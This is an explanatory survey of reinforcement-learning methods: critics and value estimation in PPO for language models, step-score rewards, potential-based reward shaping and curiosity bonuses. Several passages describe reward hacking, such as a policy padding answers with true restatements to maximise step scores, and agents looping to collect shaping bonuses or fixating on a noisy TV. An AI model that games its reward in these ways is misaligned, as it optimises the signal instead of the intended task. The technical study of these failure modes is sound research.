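A later comparison on smaller models was less favourable to critics. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with several methods and averaged their accuracy on seven mathematics tests. GRPO, which uses a group average instead of a critic, scored 35.4 percent with the smaller model and 38.5 percent with the larger. Two critic-based methods scored lower at both sizes, with ordinary PPO at 34.6 and 37.5 percent and their version of VAPO at 32.0 and 37.6 percent.

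### Estimates that stay flat while the true value jumps

In 2024, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues proposed VinePPO, which replaces the critic with Monte Carlo values, computed by averaging the results of several continuations from the same prefix. This avoids the critic's errors but requires the model to generate much more text. Two papers from 2026, which share several authors, instead use continuations to check critics.

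Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, measured the value at 19 points in each of 64 answers from a model in PPO training, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The measured values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimates barely moved. The researchers call this *value flattening*. As training went on, the critic became better at distinguishing answers that would succeed from those that would fail, but its estimates varied less within each answer.

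Part of their explanation comes from the critic's loss, the quantity that its training minimises. Let v₁ to v_T be the critic's estimates for the T tokens of one answer, v̄ their average, and R the final reward. With λ = 1, every token has the same target, R, so the loss is the average of (vₜ − R)². The difference vₜ − R equals (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R). Squaring this sum produces the cross term 2(vₜ − v̄)(v̄ − R), which averages to 0 because deviations from an average always cancel. This leaves:

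average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term measures how well the average estimate fits the result. The second is the variance of the estimates within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation. Suppose a correct answer has four tokens with estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The fit term is 0.25 and the variance is 0.05, for a loss of 0.30. Four estimates of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25.

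Despite this penalty, an accurate critic still has a lower loss than a flat one. Suppose every answer has an even chance of success at first, and its second half reveals whether it will succeed. An accurate critic gives 0.5 for the first half and then 1 or 0. Its average squared loss is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for a critic that always gives 0.5. The variance term is larger for the accurate critic, but its better fit lowers the loss by more. With enough data and capacity, training on the squared loss still leads to the true values. The penalty matters when the critic hasn't yet learned to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones.

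Li and colleagues also point to overlap between successive prefixes, which differ by one token and have nearly the same internal representations in the critic. Training on all of them therefore repeats almost the same update many times, which can make the critic's estimates for them more alike.

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Moves have random outcomes, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Researchers can compare the critic's estimates with the true value of every cell. When Li and colleagues enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the estimates became smoother and less accurate. Some of this smoothing may be due to there being less training data per cell.

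The proposed remedy, SP³O (Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization), trains the critic at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, with a fourth at 95 percent in long answers. The policy still trains on every token. Compared with ordinary PPO, SP³O reduced the critic's squared error by 36 percent at the 30 percent point, 11 percent at the 60 percent point and 21 percent at the 90 percent point. Because the critic trained at these same points, the figures are weaker evidence about its accuracy in the rest of the answer. The paper's examples of full value profiles, from a handful of selected prompts, also favour SP³O.

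The policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests also rose, from 37.6 to 45.6 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 48.5 to 50.5 percent for one with 8 billion. With GRPO, the averages were 39.3 and 47.9 percent.

The two proposed causes don't fully explain these gains. When the researchers chose the three points at random in each answer, the smaller model scored 36.6 percent, slightly below ordinary PPO. Three random points also limit the variance penalty to a few estimates and usually lie far apart, so under either explanation the score should have improved. Coverage of the end of the answer appears to matter too. Without the extra point at 95 percent, accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1 to 18.3 percent.

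### A critic that adds up evidence

Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction as an answer develops. At five stages of PPO training, they took 512 answers and measured the value at nine points in each, using 128 continuations per point. They checked how often the critic's estimate and the measured value moved in the same direction. Guessing would be right half the time. The critic was right 50.34 percent of the time at the first stage and 45.91 percent at the last.

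In one answer, the model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 in a particular case and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Their alternative uses a property of probabilities that becomes simple when one works with *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Let V be the chance of success after some prefix, and let a be the next token. The chance that the model writes a and later succeeds is V × P(a | success), where P(a | success) is how often a comes next among the continuations that succeed. The chance that it writes a and later fails is (1 − V) × P(a | failure). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds after the token:

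new odds = old odds × P(a | success) / P(a | failure)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5, so the odds are 1. If the next token is four times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise to 4 and the chance of success to 0.8. If the token after that is 16 times as common in failed continuations, the odds fall to 0.25 and the chance to 0.2.

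A standard critic produces a separate estimate for each prefix, whereas the critic in TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) produces one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total from log-odds into a probability. It still trains only on the final reward, using cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. The learned numbers aren't guaranteed to match the true log ratios. A standard critic can produce the same sequence of probabilities, but TPPO distributes training corrections differently. The number for each token affects all later estimates, so it receives a correction from every one of them.

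On the seven mathematics tests, TPPO scored 41.6 percent with the 4-billion-parameter model and 45.9 percent with the 8-billion-parameter one, 7.0 and 8.4 points above ordinary PPO. A small model from a different family, Llama 3.2, gained 3.6 points. On tests outside mathematics, the two main models gained 4.1 and 2.1 points.

### Why a slightly better critic trains a much better policy

These gains are surprisingly large given how little the critic improved. To compare critics on equal terms, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained several critics on its answers. The standard critic was right about the direction of change 50.5 percent of the time and TPPO's critic 52.7 percent, both close to the rate expected from guessing. Counting only changes larger than the estimated measurement error raised these figures only slightly, to 51.2 and 53.9 percent.

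Measurement noise explains some of this. With 128 continuations at each of two points, the standard error of a measured change can be as high as 0.06, so the true direction of many small changes is uncertain, which pulls every critic's measured accuracy towards 50 percent. But removing the least certain changes raised TPPO's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so noise is unlikely to be making a usually correct critic look inaccurate.

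A better explanation is that the direction of change matters less than it seems, because the main experiments used λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. A critic with estimates closer to the true chance of success can still reduce the noise in each update, even if it often misjudges small changes within an answer. On AIME answers, TPPO's estimates were closer to the measured values than PPO's at every position. Its policy updates were also smaller, which suggests steadier training.

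One of the paper's ablations, experiments that change a single part of a method, supports this view. Giving a standard critic the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy on direction almost unchanged, at 50.7 percent, but still improved the policy over ordinary PPO, so better tracking of direction can't explain that part of the gain. Adding up numbers across tokens improved the policy further, but only with cross-entropy. With the ordinary squared loss, TPPO deteriorated early in training.

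Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at the last four stages. This comparison is less informative than it looks. TPPO's estimates always lie between 0 and 1, so R minus the estimate is positive in every correct answer and negative in every wrong one. The measured advantage has the same sign unless it is exactly 0, which happens when every continuation ends with the same result as the original answer. The measure so mostly reflects how many prefixes could still lead to either a correct or a wrong answer. The researchers tested each critic on its own policy's answers, and the share of intervals with any measured change was 14 to 20 percentage points higher for TPPO, which could account for most of the reported gain.

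Baseline errors can also affect training in a way that the standard proof doesn't cover. PPO uses each batch for several updates and *clips* them, so changing a token's probability beyond a set limit no longer improves the training objective. Whether the limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage. Li and colleagues show that a baseline error can therefore change the updates, even though it would cancel out in an average over unclipped ones. They don't measure how much this contributes.

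Accurate tracking should matter more when λ is below 1, and TPPO also outperformed PPO at λ = 0.95 and λ = 0. These results are consistent with a benefit from better tracking, but the gain could also come from more accurate estimates overall. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a policy with a critic whose average estimate for each answer is right but whose changes within the answer are scrambled. Neither paper includes such an experiment.

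### Giving the critic information that the policy lacks

*LE CRITIQUE* provides a cleaner test of whether reducing noise is enough to improve a policy. Venkatraman and colleagues used a *privileged value function*, a critic that sees extra information, such as the correct answer, that is withheld from the policy. The proof that a baseline doesn't bias the average update still holds as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference solution meets this condition because it exists before the model starts writing, but the reward that the answer later earns doesn't, because it depends on the tokens the model chooses.

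The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models on generated reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku. In the program task, the critic received the model's other answers to the same question, along with their rewards, instead of a reference solution. All these runs used λ = 1, so the extra information could affect the policy only by reducing noise.

Policies trained with the privileged critic earned more reward than those trained with an ordinary critic in all four comparisons, and more than those trained with a group average in the three that included one. The largest gain over an ordinary critic was on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn. A critic that sees the solution only has to compare the partly filled grid with it, while an ordinary critic has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, which amounts to solving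 much of the puzzle.

Explained variance shows how much of the noise a critic removes:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (R − V) / variance of R

Explained variance is 1 for a critic that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than a constant. The privileged critic had a higher explained variance in every task. Its lead was largest on Sudoku and smallest on the puzzles with eight answers per question, and the gains in reward followed the same pattern. This supports the view that a better baseline can substantially improve a policy simply by reducing noise, although each result comes from only two or three runs.

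An ordinary critic did worse than the group average on Sudoku and slightly worse on the program task. To reduce this risk, Venkatraman and colleagues propose TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρ × critic's estimate

Training starts with ρ = 0 and, after each batch, adjusts it to the value that would have best predicted the rewards. The new ρ applies only to the next batch, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the rewards of the answers it helps to grade. On a slightly different set of four tasks, TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four. It beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one and remained below it on Sudoku.

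A separate experiment suggests that the usual choice between λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 is too coarse. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, at which the final reward still has 40 percent of its weight 8,192 tokens earlier. At λ = 0.95, it would have practically none. On the puzzles, λ = 0.999888 clearly increased reward compared with λ = 1, with both the ordinary and the privileged critic.

### Critics for agents that take many steps

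A language model that searches the web or edits a program may need dozens or hundreds of tool calls before it earns a reward. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) train a critic for such tasks at the points where the agent replaces its long history with a summary. The agent can resume from each of these points several times, so the researchers can check the critic against new continuations.

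Running many continuations from every point would be too expensive. FOCUS therefore chooses the points where another continuation should reduce the expected error of the value estimate the most. It then combines the critic's estimate V with the average result G of the n continuations from that point:

refined value = (V + nG) / (1 + n)

If the critic gives 0.8 and three continuations average 0.2, the refined value is 0.35. If the next summary point has a refined value of 0.6, every token the agent wrote between the two points gets an advantage of 0.25. This corresponds to λ = 0, so errors in the refined values directly affect the policy. The average results also become the critic's next training targets.

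A 9-billion-parameter model trained with FOCUS answered 55.4 percent of held-out questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search. With the same generation budget per training step, the model scored 48.2 percent when trained with GRPO and 46.6 percent with VinePPO. On DeonticBench, which requires applying legal rules to specific cases, FOCUS scored 56.5 percent, GRPO 52.4 and VinePPO 49.4. The lead over GRPO shrank to 2.0 points with a 27-billion-parameter model, and its 90 percent confidence interval included zero. In a code-search task, the critic's ranking of states agreed more closely with the results of 16 continuations as training progressed.

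Where the extra continuations are run appears to matter. When Jiang and colleagues chose the points at random, the DeonticBench score was 52.7 percent, about the same as GRPO's. They also observed that agents trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls late in training and often submitted an answer right after a summary, even when they still had material to read. Jiang and colleagues suspect that rewarding every token of a successful attempt makes such early submissions easy to reinforce. Agents trained with FOCUS or VinePPO kept using their tools about as often as before.

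Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *WEIR*, reuse results from earlier attempts to train the critic. Attempts that began with the same actions share a record, and the critic's target mixes the result of the present attempt with the average of the others. The average of n other attempts gets a weight of n/(1.4n + 1). This is 0 with no other attempts, 0.67 with ten, and never more than about 0.71. The weight is limited because older attempts came from an earlier policy. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the paper reports a success rate of 87.8 percent with a 7-billion-parameter model. The rate was 6.0 points lower with a critic that used the full history and only single results as targets.

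The same paper derives that, for a reward of 0 or 1, the variance of the result equals the expected sum of the squared changes in true value along the way. A task with a 50 percent success rate has a variance of 0.25, and the true value has to move from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 before the end, so a flat critic must miss some of that change. According to Nomand and colleagues, a quarter of the turns accounted for 73 percent of the squared changes on ALFWorld. If that pattern is common, a critic could be accurate on most turns and still miss the few that decide the result.

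### When step scores become the reward

A *process reward model* is a network that scores the individual steps of an answer. Developers can use it much like a critic, and Jiang and colleagues note that some methods treat its scores as fixed estimates of value. However, a correct step can have low value. For example, a valid algebraic step may receive a high score but lead to an equation that the current policy can't solve. The true value also changes as the policy improves, while a fixed model's scores stay the same.

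The risk is greater when developers use the step scores as reward, because the policy is then trained to maximize them. If each step scores between 0 and 1 and the reward is the sum, a correct five-step solution with a score of 0.9 per step receives 4.5. Twenty restatements of the question, which also score 0.9 each because they are true, receive 18. An extra reward of 1 for a correct final answer would not make up the difference. Serious errors are also easy to offset, because a step that scores 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowers the total by 0.8, and one more restatement adds 0.9. If the same scores served only as a baseline at λ = 1, they would add noise but create no incentive to pad the answer.

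One remedy is to set the reward for the steps to the lowest step score. The five-step solution and the twenty restatements then both earn 0.9, so padding brings no gain, and a single step that scores 0.1 reduces this reward to 0.1. With the step rewards equal, the reward for a correct final answer determines whether the solution earns more than the restatements. But an additional step can lower the minimum and cannot raise it, so this rule may favour answers with little reasoning. It also does not correct errors in the process reward model, so a policy can still learn to write wrong steps that score well.

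## When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

An agent that earns reward for individual steps can gain by repeating them, as when it pads a solution with restatements or moves back and forth between A and B to collect a bonus. Moving that bonus closer to the goal doesn't prevent this. If each entry to C earns a bonus of 0.2 and attempts have no time limit, an agent in C can earn about 0.947 by stepping back to B and into C again forever, but only 0.9 by walking to the goal. Even in D, one step from the goal, turning back is worth 1.05, which is more than the 1 it would get for finishing. Any bonus above 0.19 has this effect.

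*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes this problem in an agent trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm report that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

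### Payments that cancel out

The obvious remedy is to charge the agent for moving back as well as paying it for moving forward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of payment does this safely. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its *potential*, and adds the following amount to the external reward at every step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

With *potential-based shaping*, the best policies under the combined reward are provably the same as the best policies under the external reward alone.

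The proof adds up the payments over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the terms for later states cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 at the end of the attempt, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same holds for an attempt that never ends, as long as the potential is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to 0. The total then depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

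In the corridor, let Φ be 0.222 in C and 0 everywhere else. Entering C still adds 0.2 to the reward, but leaving it now subtracts 0.222. From C, looping forever earns −0.222 in total, while walking to the goal earns 0.9 − 0.222 = 0.678.

A loop can still earn shaping reward. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so that it is −3 in B, −2 in C and −1 in D. Going from C to B and back then earns 0.38, and repeating this forever earns 2. But walking from C to the goal also earns 2 in shaping reward, plus 0.9 from the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the shaping reward around a loop can be positive, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

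The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an added reward depends only on the transition and lacks this form, it changes the best policy in some task. A reward of 0.1 for entering C is harmless when the goal reward is 1. If the goal reward were only 0.5, looping would be worth 0.53 from D, and the agent would again never finish. A designer who uses another form of added reward therefore has to know something about the task to be sure that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

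### An exact critic as the potential

Suppose the designer sets Φ to the true values of the four cells. The combined reward at each step is then the temporal-difference error of an exact critic, which is 0 for every step right and about −0.154 for a step back from B to A. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore still choose correctly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses the general result that when the potential is the best policy's values, the expected combined reward for one step equals the advantage. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) argues that easier credit assignment is the main benefit of potential-based shaping and that earlier work had underrated this benefit.

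In practice the potential is an estimate of the true values, because a designer who knew them would already have solved the task. Klassen describes a grid in which each step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time, and otherwise goes in a random direction. A reasonable potential there is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. If the agent must first collect numbered flags in order, the potential also depends on how many it has collected.

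Errors in the estimate cancel over a full episode, as they do at λ = 1 in generalized advantage estimation, but they can still mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead. With full returns, shaping subtracts the current state's potential, Φ(s), from the return at every step, so the potential acts as a baseline in a policy-gradient method.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The discount factor in the shaping formula must match the one the agent uses. Suppose the designer leaves γ out and adds a reward of 2 for entering C and a penalty of 2 for leaving it. The agent discounts the penalty because it comes a step later, so the two don't cancel. From B, each loop earns 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. Looping forever earns a total of 1.05, which is more than the 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01 from walking to the goal. The drive-reduction reward in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) also has no γ in its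 formula, although its total over an episode is bounded.

The potential must be 0 wherever an attempt ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose entering the alcove beside B ends the attempt with no external reward, but the alcove has a potential of 2. Entering it from B then earns 1.8 − Φ(B), more than the 0.81 − Φ(B) earned by walking to the goal. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to circuit design, derives a leftover term that depends on the final layout, yet concludes that any potential preserves the best policy. That conclusion holds only if the term is the same for every layout.

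When γ is 1, discounting does not shrink the leftover term in an attempt that never ends. Klassen's statement of the theorem therefore requires every policy to reach an end state eventually. The corridor would fail this condition without a time limit, because the agent can move back and forth between two cells forever.

The potential must also not depend on the action, unless the agent corrects for it. A designer might use a potential Φ(state, action) to recommend actions. The added rewards still cancel except for one term, which now depends on the agent's first action. In B, a step right is worth 0.81 and a step left 0.656. If the designer recommends the step right by giving it a potential of 0.3, its shaped value falls to 0.51, and the agent steps left. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) corrects this by adding Φ(state, action) back to the agent's value estimates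 before it chooses an action.

A potential may change during training, for example because it comes from a critic that is still learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potential depends on time. The value added when the agent arrives in a state must be the same as the value subtracted when it leaves, even if the critic's estimate has changed in between.

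Other attempts to extend the theorem have been less successful. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits a 2015 paper by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues with the first ready-made method for converting an ordinary reward function into potential-based form. But according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Their method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, reduces the weight of the added reward to zero during training, so the agent ends up learning from the external reward alone.

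### Why shaping amounts to a different starting point

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that use Q-learning. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its initial estimate for every action in a state is higher by that state's potential. Let s be the present state, s′ the next state and Q the shaped agent's estimates. The temporal-difference errors on the first step are:

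with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

with raised estimates: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action and can move outside the maximum. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates still differ by exactly Φ, so the same argument applies at every step. The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if their policies depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in a state, as most common policies do. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning with a separate estimate for each state and action, and notes that it extends to other temporal-difference methods.

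On this view, a potential is an initial guess that experience can overwrite. This explains why a wrong potential can affect how long learning takes but doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are optimistic and each action has only one possible outcome, this time grows only polynomially.

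Optimism keeps the agent trying new actions. Suppose the potential Φ is constant at 1 in all four cells of the corridor and is 0 at the goal. Each step inside the corridor then earns an added reward of −0.1, so actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't.

For small tasks, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates directly rather than adding a reward. Setting them is harder with a neural network, because changing its output for one state can change its outputs for others, so shaping may be more convenient there.

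### Bonuses that depend on what the agent has already seen

A novelty bonus usually depends on the agent's history, since a place is new only on the first visit. A potential can too. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces each state in the formula with the full list of states visited so far, and the added rewards still cancel. A designer can then reward progress through an ordered series of subgoals.

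A related approach uses a *Bayes-adaptive decision process*, in which the state includes what the agent has learned about the task. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), by Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, proposes this as a common framework for intrinsic motivation and reward shaping. If the potential depends on this larger state, the telescoping sum still applies, but the "best policy" now means the best way to explore and use what the agent learns over the whole process, rather than the best way to act once the task is known.

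Most existing novelty bonuses are not differences of potentials. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) derive a condition under which adding a history-dependent reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and a method for converting existing bonuses to meet it. They report that the method prevented agents from exploiting intrinsic rewards and sped up training in some cases.

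One simple way to guarantee this is to give each bonus when the agent earns it and subtract it on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. If the agent enters C for a bonus of 0.2 and reaches the goal two steps later, the deduction is 0.2 / 0.9², or about 0.247. The bonus and deduction then have a discounted total of 0, whatever the agent does after earning the bonus. This method requires attempts to end, and the deductions can become very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 earned 1,000 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 4,600. This creates a new credit assignment problem, because the huge deduction arrives long after the actions that caused it.

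### A class of tasks in which any such bonus is harmless

An added reward without the potential-based form can still be safe in a particular task. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove this for a memory task in which the agent sees k random symbols, one per step, and must then reproduce them in reverse order. During the answering phase, the agent sees the same observation at every step until its first mistake, which ends the attempt. They show that adding a bonus with any weight leaves the set of best policies unchanged, provided the bonus is never negative and depends only on the observations so far.

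For a given sequence, the observations depend only on how many symbols the agent gets right, because the symbols appear on a fixed schedule and a wrong answer only ends the attempt. An attempt with more correct answers therefore includes every observation from an attempt with fewer. Since the bonus is never negative, more correct answers cannot lower the total bonus. If they also raise the external return, reproducing the whole sequence maximises both.

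The external return always rises with correct answers if each one pays 1/k immediately. If the agent is paid only at the end, it may do better by stopping early. One more correct answer raises the payment from τ/k to (τ + 1)/k but may delay it by a step, so it is worthwhile if γ(τ + 1) > τ. The proof requires this for every τ up to k − 1, which gives the condition

γ > (k − 1)/k

For ten symbols, the condition requires γ to exceed 0.9, and the experiments used at least 0.99. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the last answer ends the attempt at the same step whether it is right or wrong. But γ = 0.5 would be too small, because a deliberate mistake after one correct answer would be worth 0.05 when answering begins, compared with 0.002 for reproducing all ten symbols.

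In the experiments, two novelty bonuses changed the average success rate of each of six types of network by at most 0.08. One of the bonuses was always zero in this task, so only the other tested the prediction. The result also depends on the agent having no control over what it sees except by ending the attempt, whereas designers mostly add novelty bonuses to tasks where the agent has to search for something.

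### What a learner with limited data reaches

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, an agent may never find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes building a potential from a language model's feedback, notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states. The paper leaves open whether its own potential speeds up or slows learning.

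Malegaonkar and colleagues measured a similar failure with rewards that aren't potential-based but were meant to preserve the best policy. Their agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path to a visible goal, which gave a reward of 1. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start. Each attempt lasted at most 128 steps and the path changed between attempts, so the agent had to find it by trial and error and remember it. With no added reward, agents with memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 percent of attempts.

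In one variant, the agents also earned 0.1/128 each time they stepped onto a tile they had already visited. Doing this forever would earn at most 0.156, while reaching the goal is worth at least 0.53, even on the last step. The best policy was therefore still to reach the goal, but success fell to between 2 and 7 percent. A likely reason is that the two behaviours earn similar amounts early in training. Revisiting tiles for a whole attempt reliably earns about 0.07, and an agent that reaches the goal 15 percent of the time can expect only 0.08 to 0.15 from it.

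Another variant gave a penalty of 1/128 for every step off the path. Success fell to zero for every type of network. The agents stayed on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no external reward to learn from. The paper states that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because the agent can avoid falling. Strictly, this is true only of an agent that already knows the path, since one that has to find it will sometimes fall. But the penalty for those falls is small. The most successful type of network fell about seven times per attempt when a novelty bonus helped it to learn, for a total penalty of about 0.05. The agents therefore stood still because they had failed to learn, not because the penalty made it sensible.

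A similar penalty on movement caused no collapse in a second task, where the agent had to remember an object and later choose the matching one. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a safe place where the agent can stay without penalty, but their appendix describes an action that carries no penalty. A more likely explanation is that the agent regularly receives the external reward, because a random choice is right half the time.

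On the invisible path, adding either of two novelty bonuses restored learning despite the penalty, and the two strongest types of network reached success rates of 55 to 59 percent. According to the paper, the bonuses did not work by outweighing the penalty, because one of them averaged just 0.3 times the penalty for a fall at each step. However, the agent receives this bonus throughout the attempt and the penalty only when it falls. Over 128 steps the bonus adds up to about 0.29, several times the total penalty for seven falls.

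## Bonuses for novelty and surprise

The novelty bonuses that restored learning on the invisible path are among many intrinsic rewards for experiences that are rare for the agent or hard for it to predict. An agent that seeks out such experiences may reach the external reward long before one that acts at random. These bonuses require no knowledge of the task, so they lead to external reward only if it happens to lie among new or surprising experiences. Designers expect most of these bonuses to shrink as the agent learns, so that the external reward determines the final policy, but whether a bonus does shrink depends on what it measures.

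### Visit counts

The simplest bonus falls with N, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

bonus = β / √N

The constant β sets the size of the bonus. The square root comes from statistics. The standard error of an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is proportional to the agent's remaining uncertainty about the average reward in that state. With β = 1, it shrinks as follows:

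| Visit | Bonus for this visit | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 198.5 |

Suppose the agent is in B and has entered A 99 times and C three times. A step left to A now gives a bonus of 0.1 and a step right to C gives 0.5, so the bonus favours the less familiar side before the agent has ever found the goal. The bonus also shrinks with each visit, so it eventually stops favouring loops. If B were the only state with a count bonus, shuttling between A and B would beat walking to the goal only while that bonus was above about 0.17, and it would fall below that level by the 35th visit.

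In a video game, the same screen may never appear twice, so every count would stay at 1. Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed *pseudo-counts* in 2016 to solve this problem. A model assigns a probability ρ to the present screen, trains on it once, and then assigns it a new probability ρ′. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the pseudo-count as approximately

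1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

If the model simply uses frequencies, a screen that made up 5 of the last 100 has ρ = 5/100 and ρ′ = 6/101, for a pseudo-count of 5.3. A better model also raises the probability of similar screens, so a screen the agent has never seen can already have a pseudo-count above zero. The bonus depends on which screens the model treats as similar. The agent keeps getting a high bonus in familiar places if the model reacts to a flickering background, and gets almost none in a new place if the model ignores an important detail.

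### Prediction error and the noisy television

A prediction-error bonus uses a network f that predicts the next observation x′ from the present observation x and the action a:

bonus = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The function φ reduces an image to a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the formula adds up the squared errors over that list. Because f trains on the agent's experience, the bonus shrinks wherever outcomes become predictable.

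In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the external reward nor a signal that the game had ended, since that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, rewarding an agent just for staying alive produces a high score. In one version, a network learned features by inferring which action had led from one observation to the next. Agents trained with these *inverse-dynamics features* scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. They learned to avoid dying because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

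In some games, curious agents scored lower than random agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often tracks the score because game designers use rewards to guide players towards new things. Results from games may therefore overstate how well curiosity tracks external reward in other tasks.

Prediction error doesn't fade if outcomes are random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability each time the agent presses a button. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every press, however long f is trained. With γ = 0.9, pressing the button forever is worth 2.5, while reaching the goal in the corridor is worth at most 1. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent stays in front of a television that shows static.

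Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this problem in their games, so they built an environment to test it. The agent had to cross a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stand still, and it earned a reward of 1 only in the room furthest from its starting point. Agents trained on the external reward alone never found that room. With the curiosity bonus, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, both with inverse-dynamics features and with features from a random network, but agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

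Inverse-dynamics features should filter out randomness that the agent can't influence, because that randomness doesn't help to identify the agent's action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this filter fails when the agent has a remote control for the noisy TV, since the picture then depends on what the agent does.

### Separating novelty from randomness

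*Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, avoids predicting the future. It passes each new observation x′ through a network g whose weights are random and never change. A second network, ĝ, trains to reproduce the output of g:

bonus = ‖ĝ(x′) − g(x′)‖²

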